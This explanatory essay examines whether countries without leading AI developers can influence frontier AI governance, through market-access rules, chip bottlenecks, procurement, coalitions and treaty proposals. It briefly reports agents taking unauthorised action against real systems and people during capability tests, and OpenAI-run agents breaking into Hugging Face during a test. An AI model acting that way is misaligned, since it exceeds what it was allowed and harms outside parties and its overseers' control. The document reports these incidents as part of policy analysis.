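# Whether countries without leading AI companies can shape how frontier AI is governed

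## What countries without AI companies or their data centres are asking for

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, tests, standards and agreements that governments use to try to control the most capable AI models. A handful of companies build these models, almost all of them in the United States and China, but the models affect people in every country. Most governments therefore have to deal with a technology that foreign companies design under foreign law, and many now want a say in how those companies build and test it. What they can get depends partly on what they ask for and partly on their bargaining power. A country with a rich market or a chip factory has more to bargain with than a country with neither.

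### Frontier models and the moment of training

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose AI", or GPAI, is the term in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 for models that can perform many different tasks. A general-purpose model that trails far behind the leaders is not a frontier model.

Legislators who set a numerical threshold for regulating AI models usually base it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares these thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", though its developer may contest this. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶.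 South Korea also uses 10²⁶, but a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations can therefore count as a systemic risk in the EU without meeting South Korea's threshold.

During training, the developer (the company that makes the model) runs huge quantities of data through the model and adjusts it until it performs well. During deployment, the company offers the finished model for people to use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's policy site OECD.AI, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Training one of today's leading models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, however many people use it. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, and it can run in many countries at once.

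The developer determines most of a model's abilities before the model is sold abroad, and every product built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and the safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. A government that regulates deployment can punish the user or block the service, but it can't remove the ability from the model.

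To regulate training, a government needs a company it can address an order to, premises it can inspect and a penalty the company cannot avoid by staying out of the country. A host state, meaning one where leading developers are based, has all three. A foreign government has almost no leverage before release, because the developer has no product on sale there, no customers and often no local office. It gains leverage when the developer wants to enter its market, because it can then impose a market-access rule, which is a duty the company must meet before or while it offers the model there. Companies can also treat countries differently at that stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers free access to its models only in countries on a supported list. A government that imposes demanding rules may therefore get a safer model, the same model with extra paperwork, or no model.

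Some harm also occurs before any sale. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. Agents are models that carry out tasks on computer systems with little supervision. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. Developers run many such tests before release, so a rule that applies only from the point of sale would not cover them.

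### How much of the world's computing sits in two countries

Training frontier AI takes data centres full of specialised chips. According to the OECD.AI article, US firms controlled nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing in October 2025, China 15 per cent and Europe 5 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, published almost the same US and Chinese shares for May 2025, but it counted computing by where the machines are located rather than by who controls them.

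In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate where AI computing had ended up since 2022. It put 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries. China's lower share in this newer estimate does not show a decline, because the older estimate counts known clusters of machines at one date, while the newer one adds up several years of shipments.

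China's share is the least certain of these numbers. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is roughly a third of the country's total.

Ownership is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Much of that capacity is used for work other than frontier training, and Epoch AI notes that organisations other than the top developers use a great deal of the world's AI computing. Europe's 5 per cent share of computing therefore does not measure its share of frontier training, which is probably smaller.

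### Four kinds of non-host state

A non-host state is one with no leading developer. Writers often say "middle power" instead, but international-relations scholars have never agreed on what that term means. Some reserve it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues define it as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so "cannot regulate at the point of model creation", but has some influence through its market, its region or its own rule-making. Their twenty cases range from France to Kenya, so the countries they cover do not all have the same means of putting pressure on a company.

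In the strict case, a country has no developers and none of the computing they depend on. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) draws on a global census of public cloud chips that sorts countries into a "Compute North", with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South", which can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert", with no meaningful capacity. Desert countries are strict cases, as are many countries in the South whose machines no leading developer needs. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample, Kenya and Nigeria probably come closest to the strict case. Both have drafted bills that would impose some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, but neither country has enacted them.

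Other countries host large data centres. The United Arab Emirates is the best-known example, with Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster inside a planned five-gigawatt American-Emirati campus. *Beyond Training* lists three levels at which a country can control computing: the territory where the hardware is located, the nationality of the company that provides the computing, and the nationality of the chip maker. The Emirates control the territory, but American companies share in the operation, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes the project as dependent on the US government, Nvidia and OpenAI. It says that domestic data centres generally bring "partial sovereignty gains".

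*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a country usually has legal authority over a data centre on its soil. But the operator's home government may claim authority too, and so may the government of the people whose data is stored there. Developers also may not need any particular host. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) points out that training, unlike everyday use, does not have to happen near the customer, and argues that companies might therefore train advanced models in countries such as India. The same freedom lets them move to another country when a host asks too much.

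A supply-chain bottleneck is an input to AI that few countries can supply. Taiwan is the clearest example, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds Europe, Japan and South Korea, which supply memory chips, materials and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. A bottleneck gives a government direct power only over hardware, so to affect anyone's model it has to threaten to withhold products that its own companies depend on selling. Controlling a bottleneck also doesn't by itself give a government information about AI systems. Taiwan is one of eight jurisdictions in which Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

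Large markets, above all the European Union, can set conditions that developers must accept to sell there. Brookings holds that access to the EU market has already changed how big American technology companies behave, but this claim is about technology companies in general and doesn't show how frontier developers respond. The EU also has the most law to enforce. Schwab and colleagues found 85 binding provisions on general-purpose AI, of which 26 belong to the EU and 18 to Brazil.

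Most of the evidence on outside influence comes from data-centre hosts, bottleneck states and large markets. Countries without AI companies or their data centres have rarely had a binding rule in force, so there is little evidence on whether one would work. The EU falls into all three of the better-studied groups. It is a rich market, supplies chip-making machines and hosts data centres, so when a company concedes to the EU, it is hard to tell which of these was the reason. Kenya's government therefore cannot assume it would get the same result.

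France, Canada and Britain are close to the boundary between host and non-host states. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither company had used 10²⁶ operations in a training run by the end of July 2026. One much larger run could make either country a host state, and President Macron told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that France intends to join the race for frontier models. Britain produced DeepMind, a leading laboratory that still works in London, but Google, a Californian company, bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with the developers' agreement, an arrangement that few other non-host states could copy quickly.

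### Evidence, remedies and participation

The demands that non-host states make of developers and host states fall under three heads.

Evidence here means test results, which show what a model can do, and incident reports, which show what it has done. Macron wants to be able to produce test results instead of relying on a few private actors. "We must build the capacity to audit these models", he said in a speech reported in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Incident reports matter just as much to a government that has to explain an intrusion, as Australia's did after the breach of a Medicare portal.

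A remedy is what a person or state can obtain after being harmed, such as compensation, a correction, a ban or a penalty. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. Such an order protects people from future harm but does not compensate those already harmed, who need to bring a separate claim against someone within a court's jurisdiction.

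Countries that ask for participation want a part in making the rules. No African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a 2024 treaty. Eleven states from outside the organisation did, five of them Latin American and the others high-income members of the OECD. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, when the text was already open for signature. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) attributes the wider pattern of limited participation to the concentration of companies and research institutes in the leading countries, which gives those countries dominant influence over technical standards and ethical principles.

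Governments often present these demands together. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes a call by the leaders of more than twenty countries for independent evaluation, shared incident reports and a possible new UN institution. But governments can win one demand without the others. For example, a country may receive a full incident report but have no court in which to use it, or sit on a committee that never sees test results.

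Schwab and colleagues say the more pressing issue for many governments is getting a fair share of AI's benefits. These include access to computing, training for workers, and models that handle local languages. A country could get all of this without developers changing how they build or test their models.

### What counts as shaping the outcome

Officials tend to describe any new rule or declaration as influence. A more useful measure is how far back toward the making of the model the effect goes, on a scale with three steps:

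1. Developers change what they build or how they test it.
2. The country changes what companies sell or what people use within its borders.
3. The country changes only what it knows, or what it can claim, after the event.

If a developer added a safety test to its release procedure because a foreign government required it, that would be step 1, and people in other countries would benefit too. Chile offers a modest example of step 2. Its consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues. Nothing suggests that any model changed. India's guidelines propose a national database to which AI incidents can be reported without threat of penalty. If the database works as intended, India will know more about AI incidents,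 which is step 3.

The steps measure reach, and a lower step can be worth more to the people concerned. A ban on one harmful product may protect a country's citizens better than a slight change to a developer's testing. But a rule confined to one national market gives little protection against the harms that worry governments most, such as help with biological weapons or an agent that breaks into systems during a test. These harms can start in another country, so they have to be prevented at step 1.

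A change also counts only if the developer would not have made it anyway. Companies adjust their testing for their own reasons or because a host state asks, so a foreign rule introduced in the same month may be wrongly credited with the change. The text of a law is even weaker evidence. Of the 382 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found across the twenty jurisdictions, 22 per cent are binding, and where duties exist they mostly fall on the businesses, platforms and public bodies that use AI. This suggests that most non-host states have been aiming at the two lower steps. The survey covers legal texts and not their enforcement, so it cannot show how often these states reach even those steps.

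## The case that outside pressure on AI development fails

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), Anton Leicht argues that countries without leading developers should give up trying to change how those developers build their models. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He addressed the essay to AI safety advocates, meaning researchers, funders and campaigners who work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many of them have lobbied the EU, Britain and other governments for safety rules or a treaty, hoping to affect development in the United States and China. Leicht thinks this plan was always doubtful and is now untenable.

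He counts market-access rules as part of the same plan. A rule that formally covers only sales in one country forces a developer to change the model it sells everywhere if the market is too valuable to give up and a separate product for it would cost too much. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect.

### Why Leicht expects foreign rules to fail

Leicht accepts that foreign regulation of technology has worked before, citing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Mid-level officials can settle rules like these while few senior politicians are paying attention. Companies then organise around the rules, and the law is hard to remove by the time opposition forms. He thinks this works best the first time, because opponents of each later law mobilise sooner. Heads of government now treat AI as too important to leave to technical officials, and Washington watches closely which foreign authorities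 try to bind American technology companies. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming of such attempts.

A rule may still pass, but he expects resistance once it begins to burden developers. A developer that finds a provision too burdensome can ask the US government for help and use its own economic weight, and European governments will be selective about which disputes they pursue because they fear retaliation. He calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which tells developers how to meet the AI Act's duties, a very effective tool, but doubts that the EU will enforce it against real resistance. He also doubts that the transparency it brings adds much to what California's Senate Bill 53 already requires.

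Leicht is more dismissive of the United Nations, which he thinks has no real influence over an issue when a major power objects. Advocates of "red lines" for AI at the UN reply that an agreed text would be useful once public concern rises. Leicht sees no way Washington would let other countries decide its AI policy, since refusing them wins votes at home and officials want full control over domestic development. The most honest plan he knows of comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety. As he describes it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He considers the plan impossible to sell because no country could back out halfway and each would gain a great deal by deserting the others.

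Leicht also thinks the attempt does damage. In Washington, opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European imports. Advocates who openly set out to constrain the United States from outside have made it harder to get even treaties that would have done so incidentally. In their own countries, governments short of money distrust people who would use the nation's bargaining power on the world's behalf, and stop listening to them even on subjects where their expertise would be welcome. He bases this on his own reading of the politics and offers no survey or interviews. The damage he describes also falls on campaigners, and a finance minister who demands test results from a developer doesn't have the same reputation to lose.

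### Resilience, economic protection and access

Leicht thinks advocates should help governments prepare for models they can't control. Criminals may use AI against rich populations whose governments were slow to react. The United States could respond by regulating the models, but he thinks European governments couldn't and would have to pay for defences instead. Europe's rearmament gives them a budget for those defences and a reason to buy them.

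The economic danger is that income moves from a country's workers to American AI companies. The US government can tax those companies and redistribute the money, which a foreign government can't easily do. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay from mid-2026, Leicht recommends labour policies like Denmark's, which let employers dismiss people quickly but give those workers generous temporary benefits and retraining from the state. He also wants countries to keep work that an AI-rich economy will still need, such as precision manufacturing in Germany and Japan or drug production in India.

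Leicht and Ball (2026) say in *The Race Worth Winning* that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adapting AI depends on having good models to use, so Leicht treats importing AI as a matter of state policy.

### How the import policy would work

In *Import Imperatives*, published in February 2026, Leicht starts from the claim that a country without leading AI companies still needs models close to the best available, because its companies compete with foreign companies that have them and its defences face attackers whose models are almost as good. He argues that it can't build such models itself, because the leaders' advantage in money, energy, chips and talent is too large and still growing. He would give modest support to companies like Mistral and Cohere, which can copy the leaders' methods at lower cost. But he worries that governments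 will go further and push their own businesses to use a weaker national product, while putting off the import deals they need.

Countries now import most of their AI through openly published models, consumer subscriptions, or APIs, which let a customer's software use a model on the developer's servers. Leicht considers none of these dependable. Open models are usually a generation behind and their publishers may stop releasing them, while developers keep changing their prices, terms and products. He wants governments to sign framework agreements with the major developers that would secure certain capabilities for the government and set guarantees and conditions for private companies' contracts. OpenAI already has partnerships with individual countries, but he finds most of them too narrow. The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal came closer to what he wants, though it had stalled by the time he wrote.

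The agreements should guard against three dangers, each with its own remedy:

- **Rising prices.** The supplier charges more each year or withholds the full version of its model. The importer needs to be able to switch, so its data-centre contracts should allow models from more than one developer, and its software should work if another model replaces the current one.
- **Restricted supply.** Running AI for foreign customers uses chips that the supplier could use for training or for customers at home. A country can't stockpile AI as it can oil. It can buy from providers in several places, such as Norway and the Gulf, and build some capacity of its own if it accepts the expense.
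- **A complete cut-off.** Leicht thinks no country can afford full protection, because running a whole economy on home-built models and chips would ruin it in peacetime. It can keep secure data centres for national security work, and allies can jointly keep a company like Mistral going as a fallback.

Events soon weakened the case for this policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave access only to a short list of American companies. In *Cut Off*, published that May, Leicht concluded that security fears, a shortage of chips and growing US government control would make frontier access scarce. A country could no longer count on getting much influence from being an "interested buyer". He put more emphasis on a swap in which a country offers sites and cheap power for American data centres, and the companies guarantee access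 in return. A company that broke the deal would be left with an expensive data centre and no electricity, and if Washington ordered it to do so, the companies would lobby against the order to protect their investment.

By mid-June the US government had used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic and, according to Leicht, effectively cut off global access to another of the company's models, Claude Fable 5. Washington later accepted the model's release, but the cutoff was the third danger on Leicht's list, one he had called a nuclear option four months earlier. He still advises countries to move towards American AI, though he admits that the drawbacks include entrenched dependence and "geopolitical submission". Gideon Rachman sees dependence itself as the danger. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already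 too dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make them more so.

The swap is also of little use to a country without spare electricity, suitable sites or money. Leicht uses "middle powers" to mean advanced economies, roughly the G20 without the United States and China, and he says that low- and middle-income countries have far fewer options. He also recommends that countries negotiate jointly, which might help Kenya somewhat, but Kenya couldn't expect terms as good as Australia's.

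### Predictions and values

Some of Leicht's claims are predictions, such as that Washington will defend developers against a costly foreign rule. Others are judgements about what a government should want, namely that it should put national wealth and power first and accept a great deal of dependence in exchange for good models. A government could believe all his predictions and still disagree with those judgements. Leicht accepts that a country that kept American AI out might keep growing and live well by today's standards. He objects that it would become poorer and weaker relative to others, but voters may care less about that than he does.

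The judgement about national interest is more contestable. If a frontier model helped someone make a biological weapon, people in Lisbon would be in danger along with everyone else, so Portugal has a selfish reason to want the model tested. Leicht answers in a footnote that advocates have had little success persuading governments of this. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the governments are right. His better reply, in the main text, is that a country confronting Washington over frontier rules bears the burden alone while the whole world benefits. A group of countries could share that burden, if they could stay united.

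Pessimism about whether middle powers can catch up doesn't settle what they should ask for. Forethought, a research organisation, shares much of his pessimism and also advises these countries against building their own frontier models. But it says they should demand a slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance, and seek assurance that a superintelligent system would refuse to crush them. It grants that Washington may refuse to slow down.

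Leicht's main prediction is hard to test. He expects enforcement to fail if a rule becomes burdensome, so whenever a developer complies, he can answer that the rule was not a burden. A fair test needs a case in which a regulator insisted on a duty that would make a developer give up something it wanted to keep, such as an early release date.

His two proposals are also in tension. The access swap works only if a foreign government can make an American company, and through it Washington, keep a promise. A government with that much leverage could ask for incident reports or test results in the same contract. Companies would resist this more than a promise of access, because access brings in revenue and safety duties cost money. But a country with data centres to offer still has some choice about whether to use its leverage for access or for safety conditions.

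### What Leicht concedes about leverage

In *The Awareness Gap*, published in June 2025, Leicht had already described stronger forms of pressure that countries might use in desperation after falling behind. The Netherlands or the EU could restrict exports of the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. Large parts of the world could also adopt rules that slowed the spread of AI. Developers would still have their home markets but would probably attract less ambitious investment.

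Leicht published this essay seven months before his case against outside influence, so it can't be a retreat from that case. He repeated the point about chip supplies in the January essay, where he called the leverage real but its use "economically suicidal". Both measures would slow AI down by depriving developers of machines or revenue, but neither would make anyone test a model more carefully. A government might still get developers to promise testing by threatening to slow them down, provided they believed the threat. Only a few countries control a chip bottleneck. The others would have to rely on regulation across many markets, which requires coordination that Leicht doubts they can sustain.

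Leicht also writes that middle powers "might once again affect AI development" from a position of strength, which he thinks they would reach by pursuing their own interests first. So for countries like South Korea or the Netherlands, he and his opponents disagree largely about timing. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that only a jointly built frontier model would guarantee that these countries don't lose out, and that this probably won't happen.

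### Leicht's position after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Afterwards, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht opposed an indefinite pause in AI development because he thought it would crash the stock market and so no politician would pass it. He could imagine a good version of a modest, coordinated slowdown in which developers moved some of their computing from training to serving customers. He had the United States and China in mind, and he doubted that inspectors could verify the limits on China's chip industry that a fair treaty would need.

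He did not withdraw the January argument. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of losing control over a model used inside a company, and said that many hasty safety rules do nothing about such cases because they apply to products on sale. That supports his doubts about market-access rules. He went a little further than before on leverage, welcoming the spread of data centres across allied countries and noting that an ally cut off from American models could refuse to let American companies use the chips on its soil. In ASPI's *New Stop the World episode*, an Australian podcast from August 2026, he discusses outside experts as safety watchdogs but mainly urges Australia to build data centres to secure its access. These interviews are weak evidence of his current view of foreign regulation, since ChinaTalk's host left the subject of middle powers for another programme.

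Washington's behaviour has changed more than Leicht's argument has. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said that an administration publicly committed to leaving AI alone had intervened abruptly once Mythos frightened it. Leicht replied that this was a logical reaction from a government that had built no capacity or expertise beforehand. In his January essay, Leicht mostly considers a United States that resists limits on its developers. If Washington has its own reasons to want models tested, a foreign government that asks for the same tests should meet less resistance, though it can claim less credit.

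### The claim that companies now make the rules

Lindsay Newman, an associate fellow at Chatham House, doubts the middle powers for a different reason. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had told them to get a seat at the table or end up on the menu. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026), published in Fortune magazine, Newman replies that this assumes states are still the main actors in great-power competition, when private companies reached the table first. Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP, and AI companies now disrupt foreign cyber operations and weapons plots, which national intelligence agencies used to do.

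Leicht thinks foreign rules fail because a powerful state sides with the company, while Newman thinks power has moved to the companies themselves. If she is right, a foreign government should worry less about Washington and more about what it can offer or deny a developer directly.

Newman's evidence shows that companies are powerful, but not that they have replaced states as rule-makers. A company's market value is the price of all its shares and GDP is a year's output, so comparing them is weak evidence of who can give orders to whom. One of Newman's examples suggests that states can still give orders to companies. When Anthropic clashed with the US administration over military use of its models, the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done so to an American firm. Newman also accepts that states have not become mere bystanders.

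The release of Mythos gives each of them some support. Anthropic chose the first users, and no foreign government was among them. Leicht reports that when the company later told the US government it planned to widen access, the government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. A foreign ministry that wanted the model therefore had to win over both Anthropic and the US government.

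## The case that these countries do have leverage

Writers who think countries without leading AI companies have leverage disagree about where it comes from. They variously point to customers, chip factories, alliances, neutral mediators, or a frontier model built jointly by several countries. A country well placed to use one of these may have nothing to offer for another, and each works only under a particular condition.

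### Buyers who set terms

Because training costs the same however many people use the model, every extra market helps a developer recover the money. If a country requires something for market access, such as a safety test before release, the developer must weigh the cost of the test against the lost sales. The EU's AI Act applies this theory. One supporter, Iradukunda, argued in 2025 that the Code of Practice will have a Brussels effect on the companies that sign it. Schwab and colleagues contrast this with the opposite view, that companies can sell one model everywhere and vary only the paperwork.

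Almost no jurisdiction outside the EU has tested the theory on developers. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only the EU has a binding law that requires developers to evaluate their models. Three quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and the prohibitions address how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do. Japan and Kenya, for example, have no law requiring developers to test their models, so if they haven't changed how developers test, that isn't evidence against the theory.

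Governments are also customers. A health ministry that buys an AI system can ask for incident reports or test results in the contract without waiting for parliament to pass a law. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) extends the idea to groups of countries, which could adopt common purchasing standards and bargain with suppliers together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says such a bloc and the companies share an interest in trust, because companies need clients who rely on them, and in stability, because a widespread failure of computer systems would hurt both.

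Buyers have this leverage only if they can realistically refuse a deal. A government that has moved its hospitals onto one company's model has little choice when the contract comes up for renewal. Chatham House therefore advises governments to require that systems from different suppliers work together, and to set aside money and negotiate with a second supplier in advance. These steps make it easier for the buyer to refuse, but the developer must also want the sale enough to accept the buyer's conditions, and a small, poor market gives it little reason to accept demanding ones.

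### Suppliers of scarce inputs

The Netherlands is a small market for AI, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A government in this position can restrict exports, or promise steady supplies in return for something it wants.

Chatham House calls this approach "specialisation". It wants governments to find one or two niches where they already have an advantage, concentrate investment there and block foreign takeovers of the companies involved. They could then trade access to those companies' scarce products for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. Choosing a niche takes foresight, because nobody knows which company will matter as much in the 2030s as ASML does now.

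Forethought finds a broader source of leverage in the rivalry between the United States and China. It thinks either superpower could develop superintelligence first or win the industrial race that follows, so the United States needs its allies, and they can use that need to bargain while helping it win. Their leverage depends on Washington believing that the race is close. If American companies pulled so far ahead that allied factories no longer mattered, the allies would lose their leverage when American power was greatest.

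South Korea is a recent example of a country gaining concessions through its control of a bottleneck. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes how Seoul responded when the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Samsung and SK Hynix both run factories in China that use American equipment. South Korea makes more than 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, by the projection Tran uses, and Washington did not want to push Seoul towards Beijing. It granted waivers that let the two companies keep equipping their Chinese factories without applying for a licence each time.

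The concession was valuable, but it only exempted South Korean companies from an American rule. A demand for safety tests on AI models would be harder to win, because Washington would have to impose a burden on its own companies. The US executive could also revoke the waivers, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might.

Brookings thinks that countries shouldn't use bottlenecks as pressure at all. Suppliers in Europe, Japan and South Korea themselves depend on American processors, models and cloud services. Brookings sees this mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint, and warns that presenting it as a weapon would provoke a confrontation. American law also applies to some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with US technology, so a supplier's government may not fully control who gets the machines.

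A supplier's threat to withhold a product works only if the buyer can't find a substitute before the supplier's own economy suffers too much. The buyer must also prefer meeting the supplier's demand to going without the product.

### Joint action, from preparing for a crisis to an embargo

Few countries have a bottleneck or a market on the EU's scale, which is why many proposals rely on countries acting as a group. The proposals differ a great deal in what the group would do.

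In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) currently see no reason for the United States to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and they don't think China can let outsiders inspect its confidential models. But they expect an opening for an agreement after a disaster, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. A crisis leaves less time to decide and makes it harder for any one party to block an agreement, and officials then tend to use whatever institutions and plans already exist.

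They therefore advise governments to prepare by drafting treaties with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They also advise governments to give their AI safety institutes a formal role in an emergency, define what would trigger it, and open private channels to other governments and to companies. Their advice for developers is to have working procedures for shutting a model down.

The paper's precedents include the Chernobyl accident, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks. Because rules followed in these cases, they can't show how often a crisis leads to no new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably led to good governance, and they treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning. In the nuclear and banking cases, powerful countries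 had suffered damage themselves and had their own reasons to want rules. Preparation can determine what an agreement contains, but the theory fails if the host states are unwilling to sign one after the crisis.

The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 was a small test of this idea. Britain's AI Security Institute got access to the model and published an evaluation in April. Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, and it offered the EU access after talks. Chatham House says that most other countries remained shut out. Britain's experience fits the advice to build expertise early, while the EU may owe its offer to the size of its market. Both got to learn about a finished model, which is only the third step on the scale of influence.

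*Capability club*, a paper from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes that the EU and countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea form a group and start by building technology together. It was written before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Members would first do joint research into new kinds of AI that might be cheaper to develop. They would then share computing power, with the EU opening its planned "gigafactories", which are large public-private data centres, to partners that contributed money and gave access to their own machines. Finally, they would offer the results to countries in the global south, which mostly choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

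ECFR leaves regulation until later because most of the intended members don't want it. Japan and India have both chosen light rules, and a club that began with safety duties might never get started. The EU has also been slow to deliver its side of the bargain. ECFR expected it to invest €20 billion in the gigafactories. The European Commission didn't open the tender until July 2026, when it offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors.

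Brookings proposes a similar approach called "modular sovereignty". Countries would share the most expensive parts of AI, such as large training runs, but keep national control over how they apply the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where who runs a system and under which country's law matters more than its cost. Governments would also commit to buying from one another's companies, giving those companies a reliable income to borrow against. Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. Even its preferred starting point, a Japanese consortium called Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remains exposed to American controls.

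Neither plan would require American developers to test anything, but both would affect frontier models by giving member countries the power to refuse them. A country with a decent substitute can turn down a foreign model whose developer won't share test results. For this to work, the members would have to build a substitute good enough to use and buy it from each other, even though each would rather support its own national company.

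The plan by Conjecture and ControlAI goes much further. It aims to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, without needing the United States or China to agree at the outset. Members would sign a binding treaty, control their exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty. The treaty would also define which kinds of AI research are too dangerous and set a penalty for each breach. Penalties would begin with stricter export controls and rise through sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right of self-defence. Leicht describes the threat as sabotage, which the plan's own summary doesn't mention, although a right of self-defence could be read to cover it.

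The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. This threshold is meant to let countries declare their support without facing retaliation while the group is still weak. After that, all members would apply each penalty together, so that a superpower could not easily single out any one of them. As more countries joined, staying outside would become more damaging, until one superpower saw an advantage in joining against the other.

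The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so under the population requirement they could not bring the treaty into force without India or several other populous countries. Nigeria would therefore have more influence under this treaty than under any plan based on chips or money.

It is still hard to see how the treaty would hold together. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against superintelligence. It argues that the coalition could work without every country if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Conjecture and ControlAI want a similar system of inspections, but their coalition would start without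 the United States, whose companies own most of the cloud. It could perhaps include the chip factories and the makers of their machines.

The paper acknowledges that timing is a further problem. Economic pressure might work early on, but a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept years of isolation to reach it. The plan fails unless the members act well before that point and each turns down whatever Washington offers it to leave. Supporters reply that harsher measures, including military deterrence, could make up for a late start, but those would be even harder for governments already reluctant to face a trade war.

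### Trusted third states

Tran's own theory is less confrontational. She argues that "technological swing states", countries with real technical ability and ties to both superpowers, can benefit from how little anyone understands about AI models. Even the developer of a large model can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer, so regulators rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trial results without knowing every detail of how they work. The United States and China can't credibly check each other's claims about AI. A third state that both trust could gain influence by running the checks or translating between their rules.

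Tran compares three countries. South Korea delays its commitments, and her main evidence that this works is the waivers for its chip companies. Singapore works with different powers on different subjects. It has many undersea cables and data centres, and in 2019 it published a Model AI Governance Framework that industry groups have since adopted as a template. India tries to change what governments think AI rules are for. Tran says it used the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi to shift attention from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and that this language carried over into later negotiations.

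The cases support some of her claims better than others. Singapore's framework shows that a small country can write rules that companies choose to follow, and India's summit shows that a host can influence an agenda. But a third state didn't verify one superpower's claim about AI to the other's satisfaction in any of the three cases. South Korea's waivers fit the theory of scarce inputs at least as well as hers, since South Korea was bargaining with memory chips and didn't certify anything.

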